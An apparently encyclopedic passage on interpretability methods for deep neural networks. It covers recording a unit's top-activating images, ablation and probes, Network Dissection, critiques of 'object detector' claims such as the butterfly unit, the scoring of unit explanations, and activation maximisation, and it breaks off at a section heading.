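# Making deep neural networks interpretable without losing accuracy: the biology-like tools of the mid-2010s and what became of them

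## Accurate networks that nobody could explain

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Given enough correctly labelled photographs, it can learn to label new ones. In the first half of the 2010s, "deep" networks, which have many layers of processing, overtook older methods at recognising images and speech. But the engineers who built them could not explain how a particular network got from a photograph of a dog to the word "Samoyed". Some researchers borrowed methods from biology to study trained networks. They recorded the activity of a network's parts, searched for inputs that activated those parts, and removed parts to see what would fail.

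### Units, layers and channels

The basic component is the unit, or artificial neuron, which turns many input numbers into one output number. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts and whether it pushes the output up or down. The unit multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, z. In the mid-2010s this was usually the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, *Nature*, 2015).

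A unit with inputs 0.5 and 2 and weights 1.2 and −0.4 computes the sum 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Because the sum is negative, the unit outputs 0. If the first input rises to 1, the sum becomes 0.4, and the unit outputs 0.4. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Without the bend at zero, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

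A layer is a group of units that takes input from the group below and passes its output to the group above. Hidden layers lie between the input and the final output. When the input is a photograph, the bottom of the network receives the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue, and the top produces one score for each possible category. LeCun and colleagues give an example in which a picture of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, scored 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf.

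In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. A convolutional layer can use fewer weights because a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. It has a set of filters, each a small group of weights that covers only a patch of the input, and it applies each filter at every position. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations, in effect a coarse map of where its pattern occurs in the image. This grid is called a channel, or in some papers a feature map.

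*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network with 256 channels in its fifth convolutional layer. Each channel is a 13 by 13 grid, so a single photograph produces 43,264 activations in that layer alone. Because one filter produces all the activations in a channel, researchers commonly treat the channel as one unit and ask what pattern it responds to.

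### Training, and a gradient that reaches the pixels

Nobody sets the weights by hand. During training the network processes a labelled example, and an objective function measures the error, meaning the distance between the scores that came out and the scores that should have. The learning algorithm then computes a gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives the amount by which the error would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

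w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here w is a weight, E is the error and η is the step size. The algorithm, called stochastic gradient descent, repeats this update over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Engineers then measure the network's performance on a test set, which consists of examples left out of training.

Backpropagation finds the gradient for a weight deep in the network using the chain rule of calculus. If a small change in x changes y by some factor, and a small change in y changes z by another, then the effect of x on z is the product of the two factors. Backpropagation applies this rule one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input.

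The calculation need not stop at the lowest weights. LeCun and colleagues describe it running all the way down to the external input, and there it gives, for each pixel, how the result at the top would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A researcher can also start from any hidden unit instead of from the output. In training, the photographs stay as they are and the weights move. To study a finished network, one freezes the weights and moves the image:

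x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where x is the image and a is the activation of the chosen unit. The sign has flipped because the aim is now to raise a quantity, where training lowers one. The machinery is otherwise the same, so anyone who could train a network already had most of what this kind of experiment needs.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Most of the networks that people first examined in this way came out of the annual ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose categories follow WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. The challenge used a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, and the organisers withheld the test images' labels while the contest ran.

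Entrants submitted five guesses for each test image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which all five guesses miss:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

N is the number of test images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not, so one correct guess out of five makes an image's contribution zero. The measure allows five guesses because each photograph has only one label but may well contain several objects, and a program should not be penalised for also naming one of the others. The organisers also tried two stricter or subtler measures, and all three ranked the entries in the same order.

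The winners of 2010 and 2011 ran simple classifiers on image features that people had designed by hand, with errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network that had an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (A version that also learned from extra ImageNet pictures reached 15.3%.) Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a turning point. Most entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 11.7% that year and 6.7% in 2014. The organisers had changed some of the categories before 2012 but did not change the dataset afterwards, so the results from 2012 to 2014 are directly comparable.

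The corresponding human error rate was 5.1%, measured from one well-practised annotator using an interface that showed 13 example pictures next to each category name. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result to beat it, as far as its team knew, but added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Much of the human error came from fine distinctions, such as those among 120 kinds of dog, and from people not realising that a category was on the list. So these networks were clearly more accurate than other programs, but they were shown to be more accurate than people only on a rather odd test.

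The Toronto network became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The network has 60 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, and 650,000 neurons, counting each position in a channel as a separate neuron. For several years, AlexNet and close copies of it were the standard networks for researchers to study.

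### Sixty million known numbers

Yosinski and colleagues call networks like AlexNet black boxes because they contain so many numbers and because of how their parts interact. This is true even though anyone with AlexNet's weights can follow the arithmetic from pixels to scores.

A person reading one weight per second, without sleep, would need 694 days to get through the file. Reading them all would not be enough to explain the network, because a single weight means little in isolation. A weight in the fourth layer sets how strongly one unit's output feeds into another. Its effect on a decision depends on what the lower unit responds to, which is determined by all the weights beneath it, and on what the layers above do with the result. The effect also depends on the photograph. If the lower unit's activation is zero for a given picture, the weight has no effect, whatever its value.

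Engineers built the feature extractors in older systems by hand and could explain the purpose of each stage. A deep network learns its features during training, so there is no design document to consult. LeCun and colleagues describe what tends to emerge: edges in the first layer, arrangements of edges in the second, and parts of familiar objects in later layers. This general description is useful, but it does not identify which of the 256 channels in a particular network's fifth layer matter for telling a Samoyed from a wolf.

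Someone with the complete file still lacks a shorter description that would let them predict the network's behaviour on pictures nobody has tried. Without one, failures come as a surprise. This was a practical worry in medicine, where one team found that a model for pneumonia patients had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Researchers also had reason to look inside networks to make them more accurate. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the winners of the 2013 ImageNet challenge had already done this, using a technique for visualising hidden layers to help choose the layout of their networks.

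### Networks as laboratory animals

In August 2016, Aaron Bornstein, a researcher at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, described the new work for general readers in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016). Its subtitle mentions "biology-like tools" and people who insist that interpretation is impossible. Zachary Lipton of the University of California, San Diego, one of the sceptics, doubted that researchers agreed on what "interpretability" meant. That October, *Nature* covered the same problem in *Can we open the black box of AI?* (2016), which starts from the premise that scientists must understand how machines learn before they trust them.

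Bornstein's main example was Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist at Cornell University and the company Geometric Intelligence. Yosinski told Nautilus that he wanted to understand deep networks "in the way we understand animals, or maybe even humans." Biologists have no equations from which to derive an animal's behaviour, so they poke the animal and record what happens. Yosinski and others proposed to study networks the same way, even though a mathematician could try to derive a network's behaviour from its equations. Four laboratory methods have fairly direct counterparts in the study of networks.

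| Method | In an animal | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | An electrode picks up the firing of a cell while the animal looks at various things | Software logs a unit's activation for many images, and the researcher inspects the images that score highest |
| Stimulation | The experimenter varies a stimulus until the cell responds as strongly as possible | The gradient with respect to the input alters an image step by step until the unit's activation is high (activation maximisation) |
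| Lesion | The experimenter removes or silences tissue and tests what the animal can no longer do | The researcher sets units to zero and measures the loss of accuracy (ablation) |
| Decoding | A statistical model predicts what the animal saw from the activity of many cells | A small classifier, called a probe, predicts a property of the image from a layer's activations |

Stimulation is the least exact match, because neuroscientists also use the word for driving a cell directly with an electric current. The digital equivalent would be to overwrite a unit's activation by hand. Some of the network methods have no good precedent in the laboratory. For example, the gradient calculation used to train a network can also show which pixels a decision was sensitive to, but no physiologist can compute a gradient through a living brain down to the retina.

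Networks are obviously easier to inspect than brains. An electrode reaches only a few cells, and a brain scan blurs many together. According to Nautilus, researchers established that a brain region responds to faces over multiple studies from 1992 on, using techniques such as positron emission tomography, whereas Yosinski could inspect a face-responsive unit through code while sitting in front of a webcam. Yosinski and colleagues point out that their software can display all the data flowing through the network. Their network has only one path from input to output, so whatever reaches the decision must pass through every layer, and each layer is small enough to fit on a computer screen.

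Experiments on a network can also be repeated more exactly than any experiment on an animal. With frozen weights, the same image produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. The network does not tire or learn from the experiment. A researcher can undo a lesion by reloading the saved weights, then make a different lesion in an otherwise identical copy.

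The design of an artificial system does not always capture everything that makes it work, as a case described in Nautilus shows. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to evolve a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, even though some of the components it needed were not connected to the rest. Thompson eventually traced the effect to electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts, which his wiring diagram did not show. The same layout failed on another batch of components, and the original failed when the temperature changed. A neural network's weights and the program that runs them, by contrast, describe its mechanism completely, so any explanation of its behaviour lies somewhere in data that the researcher already has.

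Even complete data have to be interpreted, however, and this is a problem that research on neural networks shares with biology. In Nautilus, Bornstein, himself a neuroscientist, quotes a 2014 review by Martha Farah, who reported the worry that functional brain images are "more researcher inventions than researcher observations." The same worry applies to a picture of what a unit responds to most strongly, since the researcher chose how to make it.

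The biological comparison has outlasted the image classifiers it developed alongside. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of its own models, and the comparison was still being used for language models in 2026.

### Studying the network as it is, or constraining it

All four methods in the table produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a network after it has been trained. They don't reduce the network's accuracy, because researchers can always go back to the intact copy to run it normally. This was much of their appeal to people who wanted both accuracy and understanding.

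The alternative is to train a model that is interpretable by design. Ordinary training searches for the weights that give the lowest error, however hard they are to understand. An engineer can narrow this search, for instance by allowing only short lists of readable rules or by adding a penalty for complexity to the objective function. The explanation of the resulting model is the computation it performs. The narrower search may miss the most accurate solution, though researchers dispute how often that happens in practice.

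Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, works on constrained models of this kind, with applications in prison sentencing and medical diagnosis. She told Nautilus that post-hoc interpretations are inherently problematic. A complex model can be explained in many ways, and she asked whether researchers simply pick the explanation they want to be correct. In her view, interpretations in areas like vision are "completely within the eye of the beholder".

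Her objection is about fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model it describes. A rule list is its own explanation, so the two always match. A claim such as "this unit detects faces" can be false even when the pictures that prompted it look convincing, because the unit might be responding to pale ovals with two dark spots, and most photographs of faces would not reveal the difference. But researchers can test the claim by showing the network a face in profile, a lion, or a pale plate with two olives on it, and measuring the unit's activation.

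## Recording what makes a unit respond

To record from a unit, a researcher runs, say, 100,000 images through the network and ranks them by the unit's activation. (For a channel, the researcher can use the highest activation anywhere in its grid.) The researcher then looks for what the top few dozen images have in common. If they all show table lamps, the natural conclusion is that the unit detects table lamps.

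The method needs no gradients or further training. But saying "this unit detects table lamps" implies that lamps usually activate the unit and other objects usually don't. The top few dozen images are weak evidence for either claim because they come from the extreme end of the unit's range. Thousands of other lamps may rank far lower, among chairs and bathtubs.

### The cat neuron

A unit that responded to cats made this kind of experiment famous in 2012. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabelled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network learned to reproduce its input from an internal description, with a penalty that favoured descriptions in which few units were active. It had a billion trainable weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The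 team, from Google and Stanford University, wanted to know whether any single unit would learn to respond to one category, as some neuroscientists suspect certain cells in the human brain do.

Besides looking at the top images, they measured how accurately each unit detected faces. They used 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects from ImageNet. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counted every picture above the threshold as a "face", and kept the best accuracy. The best unit reached 81.7%. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, so the unit made about half as many errors. The famous cat neuron, the best unit for cat faces, scored about 75% on a test with the same proportion of cats.

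Picking the best of many units and thresholds on the test pictures inflates the accuracy, but a control shows that it does so only slightly. The same selection gave 67.0% for faces when applied to the network before training, when its weights were random. To test where the selectivity came from, Le and colleagues removed the training frames in which a standard face detector found a face, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74.0% they got from the best of 100,000 simple filters. The original best unit had therefore learned something specific from the faces in the videos, even though nobody had labeled them.

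Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test pictures that activated the face unit most. They warned that this display can suffer from fitting to noise, because a picture may rank highly for some accidental reason. They therefore paired it with an image synthesised to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

### Faces in a network with no face category

Yosinski and colleagues made recording interactive. A user can hold an object up to a webcam, turn it or cover part of it, and see at once which channels change. Channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer, conv5, responded to faces and kept responding when their size, pose and lighting changed. The network had trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories, none of which is "face". Other channels responded to text and to shoulders, which aren't categories either. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect these things because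 they give partial information useful for a later decision.

The nine training images that activated channel 151 most were all of human faces. Someone with only those nine would have called it a human face detector, but it also responded to a cat in front of the camera and to a photograph of lions. Channel 2 of the same layer is a worse case for the top-image method. It responded most strongly to dog faces, and also to the flowers on a blanket, though its top nine images contained no flowers at all. (Units that respond to several unrelated things turned out to be common, and a later section deals with them.)

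A live demonstration makes it easy to test a guess, but it shows only one channel at a time, and the only measurement is the user's impression. To find out how many units in a layer respond to recognisable things, somebody had to check them all.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two networks with AlexNet's layout. One was trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection, labelled with 205 kinds of scene such as bedroom, art gallery and bookstore. The scene labels did not name objects, so any unit in the second network that responded to lamps would have developed without labels for lamps.

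A first experiment suggested that objects mattered to this network. Zhou and colleagues took pictures in which people had outlined every object and removed the objects one at a time. At each step they removed the object whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene least, and they stopped when the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96%.

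The next problem was to find which part of an image a unit was responding to. A unit high in the network can receive input from a large region, its theoretical receptive field, which is determined by the sizes of the filters below it. Zhou and colleagues measured the region that actually affected its activation. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most from a set of about 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, and ran the copies through the network. A large change in activation showed that the covered spot mattered, and together the results gave a map for each image. They centred each map on the point of highest activation and averaged the maps to get the unit's empirical receptive field.

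| Layer of the scene network | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

Pool layers follow convolutional layers and shrink their grids by keeping only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood. In pool5, the last layer before the fully connected ones, the wiring allows a unit to respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured square was only 72 pixels wide, about a seventh of the area. A researcher who knows where this smaller square lies can interpret the unit by looking at only that patch in each of the images that activate it most.

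Zhou and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to describe these patches. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 image segments that activated it most. The worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the segments that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, ranging from simple colours and lines to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues included three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit. A unit's precision is the share of its 60 segments that fitted the theme. Zhou and colleagues took units with a precision above 75% as having a clear meaning, and around 60% of the units in each layer passed.

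What the units responded to changed with depth, from colours and simple lines in the lower layers to objects and scenes in the upper ones. In pool5 of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people (at different sizes or doing different things) and six to lamps, each to a different kind. The scene network had more units that detected objects than the ImageNet network, although only the ImageNet network had been trained on object labels. But 115 of the scene network's 256 pool5 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues thought that these units might result from incomplete learning, or might respond to textures and parts that the network uses alongside objects.

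They also asked why units detected some objects and not others. Using 8,220 fully annotated pictures, they counted how often each object appeared and found a correlation of 0.54 with the number of units that detected it. They then counted the scene categories for which each object was the single most informative clue, and this count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units. So units seem to have formed mostly for the objects that help tell scenes apart. However, both figures are correlations across object types and do not show that the network relies on any particular unit, which can only be tested by silencing the unit and measuring the effect.

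### Labelling units by program

Crowd workers are slow, and two groups of workers may use different words for the same theme. Three years later, most of the same team replaced the workers with a program. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several existing image collections, in which people had outlined things pixel by pixel, into one called Broden. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, according to a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

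The program runs every Broden image through the network and finds, for each channel, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It enlarges the channel's coarse grid to the size of the picture and marks the areas above the threshold. It then compares the marked areas with the outlines of each concept, using a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the marked area and the outline) / (pixels in either)

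The program adds up both counts over the images before dividing. If a channel marks 300 pixels, the lamps in the images cover 500, and 100 pixels lie in both areas, the IoU is 100/700, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and gave each channel the label with the highest score. This cut-off is low. When the two areas are the same size, an overlap of 8% of each is enough. The cut-off is low partly because the threshold for marking pixels is fixed, and a channel that marks very little of each picture cannot cover much of a large object. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

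"Network Dissection" checked its program's labels against people's judgement, using a scene network that already had human labels. Among the conv5 units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden, the program's dictionary of concepts, has few words for the patterns there. The program cannot identify a concept that is missing from Broden, so a unit with a clear meaning may go unlabelled or get the nearest available word. For example, it gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

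An automatic score allowed networks to be compared. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of a layer's units would look as meaningful as the units themselves. They applied a random rotation to the 256 conv5 channels of a scene network, making each new channel a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network with a matching correction in the next layer would classify every picture exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than would happen by chance. The experiment does not show how well a typical unit matches its label.

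### Units in text models

The same kind of recording works on text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained one set of networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and another to predict the next character in the source code of the Linux operating system. These networks contain memory cells, units that can carry a value forward from one character to the next. Karpathy and colleagues printed passages with each character coloured by a cell's value at that point.

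Some cells had an obvious meaning. One started each line at a high value and declined slowly until the line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks or inside the brackets after an "if" in the code, and others rose as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed reliable across a passage of about 230 characters, even though training passed gradients back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that such cells form on short passages and then carry over to long ones.

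A claim that a cell tracks quotations is easier to check than a claim that it responds to faces, because every character is either inside a quotation or outside it. Most cells can't be tested this exactly. According to *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), it is hard to draw definite or quantitative conclusions from looking at individual cells, and the method becomes less useful as networks grow.

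### The butterfly unit

By the late 2010s, many papers had described units as "object detectors" because of the images that activated them most. Gale, Martin and colleagues tested this description in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) by looking at the whole ranking of images. The team was mostly psychologists at the University of Bristol, but also included Anh Nguyen, who had worked on Yosinski's toolbox. They ran the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded how thousands of units in its last three hidden layers responded to each one.

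Unit 1199 of the first fully connected layer, fc6, looked like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues had required. Gale and colleagues calculated precision from ImageNet labels, whereas Zhou and colleagues had asked people to judge the images. However, the collection contains 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, and other measures of the unit give very different results.

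| Question about unit fc6.1199 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many of its top 60 images are Monarchs? | 59 (98%) |
| How many of the 1,241 Monarchs are in the top 60? | 59 (5%) |
| How many of the 1,241 Monarchs activate it at all? | 1,169 (94%) |
| What share of all the images that activate it are Monarchs? | About 1% |

The second row is the unit's recall at that threshold, the share of butterflies it detects. A strict threshold gives almost no false alarms but misses 95% of the butterflies. As the threshold is lowered, the unit detects more of them, but false alarms increase much faster. At the lowest setting, where any activation counts, the unit responds to 1,169 Monarchs and about 120,000 pictures of other things. Another 72 Monarchs don't activate it at all.

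The 1% figure partly reflects how rare Monarchs are in the collection, at about one image in 580. If a unit wrongly responded to just 1% of the other pictures, it would produce some 7,200 false alarms, far more than there are Monarchs. It is fairer to compare rates. About 94% of Monarchs activate this unit, against roughly 17% of other images. Gale and colleagues also computed informedness, a measure less affected by rarity. It equals recall plus the share of other images that stay below the threshold, minus one, so it is 0 for a unit that carries no information about the class and 1 for a perfect detector. At its best threshold the butterfly unit scored 0.82, although about 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. The unit clearly carries information about butterflies, but anyone who concluded from its activity alone that a picture showed a Monarch would nearly always be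 wrong.

No unit in the sample did much better. Gale and colleagues measured the share of a class's images that ranked above every image from other classes. The highest score, again for a Monarch unit, was 8%. A single high-ranking image from another class can sharply lower this score, but they found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% false alarms.

Another common measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, compares averages:

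(mean for the class − mean for everything else) / (mean for the class + mean for everything else)

The measure is near 1 when the class average is many times the average for everything else. In the sample from the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest-scoring unit in any hidden layer scored 0.94 but had a precision of just 0.11 on its top 100 images. The measure can mislead badly when a unit is inactive for most images, because a class scores a perfect 1 if one of its images activates the unit and no other image does.

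Gale and colleagues then tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two newer networks, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures that included 300 buses. In VGG-16, trained on scenes, the two units with the best overlap scores responded on average eight to ten times as strongly to buses as to other pictures. Yet buses made up only 45% and 53% of the 100 images that activated them most, though even 45% is 150 times the share expected by chance. In GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, the unit with the best overlap score had no buses among its top 100 images. Some of the images counted as false alarms may contain buses, since ImageNet gives a street photograph only one label, but the GoogLeNet result is still hard to reconcile with calling that unit a bus detector.

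### Features without an object name

In their last experiment, Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 images for each unit, designed to activate it strongly while still looking like photographs, and showed each set to five or six volunteers. The volunteers were asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and to name it. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category. The figure was 4.3% for conv5, or about 11 of its 256 units, and 3.1% for fc6.

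These numbers are hard to compare with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that around 60% of units in every layer had a clear theme, because the two studies used different criteria. Zhou and colleagues accepted any theme, including "blue" and "vertical lines", while Gale's volunteers were told to answer "no" for panels that shared only a colour, shape or texture. The 4.3% therefore estimates how many units look like object detectors, and gives little information about how many have some consistent preference. One study also used patches of real photographs, while the other used synthetic images.

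A unit can also respond reliably to something people have no word or category for. Yosinski and colleagues noted that some features they saw did not correspond to natural parts, and thought the network might divide up the world differently from people. Measures based on ImageNet categories underrate such a unit. Channel 151, the face channel, would probably score badly on all of them, because ImageNet has no face category and its faces are spread across many other categories. Gale and colleagues partly accept this, concluding that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in Monarchs than in other pictures. The feature might be a certain arrangement of orange and black, though nobody has shown that.

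Gale and colleagues say the definition of "object detector" is ultimately a matter of terminology. They offer a moderate definition that requires a threshold at which the unit responds to more than half of the category's members and to more members than non-members. The butterfly unit doesn't meet it. Their data show that the top images alone don't justify a claim about the category. A researcher who wants to say that a unit responds to butterflies also has to check butterflies outside the top 60 and whatever else activates the unit.

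### How researchers label and score units now

Modern networks have far too many units for people to label by hand, so programs write most of the descriptions, and the difficult part is now checking them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring a description. It starts with a made-up unit that responds to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels for it score as follows.

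| Label | Precision (share of active images that fit the label) | Recall (share of fitting images that activate the unit) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict. The table follows Zhou and Gale. If a unit responds to pets, the correct label "pet" and the overly broad "animal" both get perfect precision, and every study that asks people only about the top images has this weakness. Recall is likewise perfect for both "pet" and the overly narrow "dog". Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU.

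Oikarinen and colleagues derived two tests from this example that any sound measure should pass. The first randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and the second adds wrong labels, making it too broad. The score should drop in both tests. Only five measures passed both: IoU, the F1 score (which is high only if precision and recall are both high), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many popular choices failed, including scoring a description on a mixture of top images and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not prove that a measure is good.

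Correlation takes account of weak activations as well as strong ones, but it requires someone to judge every image in the collection. In a second paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that this would cost about $600 for one description of one unit, with three raters per image. Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 pictures in 10,000 show a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would report about 1,300 lizards that aren't there. The team therefore showed raters mainly the images that affect the correlation most, and combined the answers using a prior estimate of how likely each image was to show the concept. This cut the cost of their whole study from a projected $108,000 to $720.

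They used the savings to compare the leading methods for describing units in vision networks. Some of these give a language model the top images and ask for a description. One, called MAIA, also lets the model generate or edit images to test its description. A simpler method, Linear Explanations, produced the best descriptions overall. It describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which can predict moderate activations as well as the highest ones and can describe a unit that responds to more than one thing.

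A common test for language models is simulation, in which a second model reads the description and predicts where in a text the unit will be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The choice of texts can distort this score too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) deals with structural shortcuts in the data used for such scoring. One of its checks scores 105 published explanations of 49 features on both stored snippets and natural stretches of text, to see whether the same explanation scores best on both.

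Everyday practice is often simpler. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), which study models that take both images and text, use the same procedure. A model receives up to five of the samples that activate a unit most and writes one sentence beginning "this neuron activates for". It then uses that sentence to sort held-out positive samples from random ones, and its F1 score on this task is a rough measure of confidence in the description. Adding heatmaps to the images raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. Five samples are far fewer than the 60 behind the butterfly unit's misleading score, and random pictures will seldom include the near misses that would show a label is too broad. Zhou's crowd workers could mark segments as misfits, which gave a low precision to any unit without a clear theme. Here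 the model is told to be specific and not to hedge, even when a unit has no clear theme, so readers need the F1 score to identify unreliable descriptions.

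## Synthesising the image a unit responds to most

In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images and found a cell in its visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, starts from this experiment. Hubel and Wiesel could discover a cell's preference only for images they had thought to show. Recording from a network has a similar limit, because the images found to activate a unit most can come only from the researcher's collection.

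Photographs also show several things at once. If a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, it is unclear from the picture alone whether the grass matters. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* to argue for building images from scratch. They reason that if an image synthesised to activate the lawn mower unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass.

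### Climbing the gradient

The method starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the unit's activation, using the gradient calculation from the first section. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced it under the name activation maximisation. They looked for

x* = argmax aᵢ(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for image x, and "argmax" means the image for which that activation is highest. The norm ‖x‖, which Erhan and colleagues held at a fixed value ρ, is the square root of the sum of the image's squared pixel values.

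A unit with two inputs shows why the search needs such a limit. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are two pixels, where 0 means average grey, and their weights are 1.2 and −0.4, as in the first section. Erhan and colleagues maximised the unit's sum before the final function is applied. Here that sum is z = 1.2x₁ − 0.4x₂, and its gradient is (1.2, −0.4) for every image. With a step size of 1, the search goes as follows.

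| Steps taken | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 120 | −40 | 160 |

The sum has no maximum, so the pixel values grow for as long as the program runs. If the software limits them to between −1 and 1, the search ends at (1, −1), a white pixel beside a black one. This image doesn't show that one weight is three times the size of the other. With the norm fixed at 1, the best image is about (0.95, −0.32), which is proportional to the weights. For a unit in the first layer, the method therefore returns the unit's own filter.

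In higher layers the gradient changes with the image, and a search could end on any of many peaks. Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. They started nine searches per unit from different random images, and most of them reached roughly the same pattern. The pattern for one unit mostly left other units less active, so it reflected something specific to that unit. But with patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer agreed. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because their data were so simple.

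### The first images from ImageNet networks

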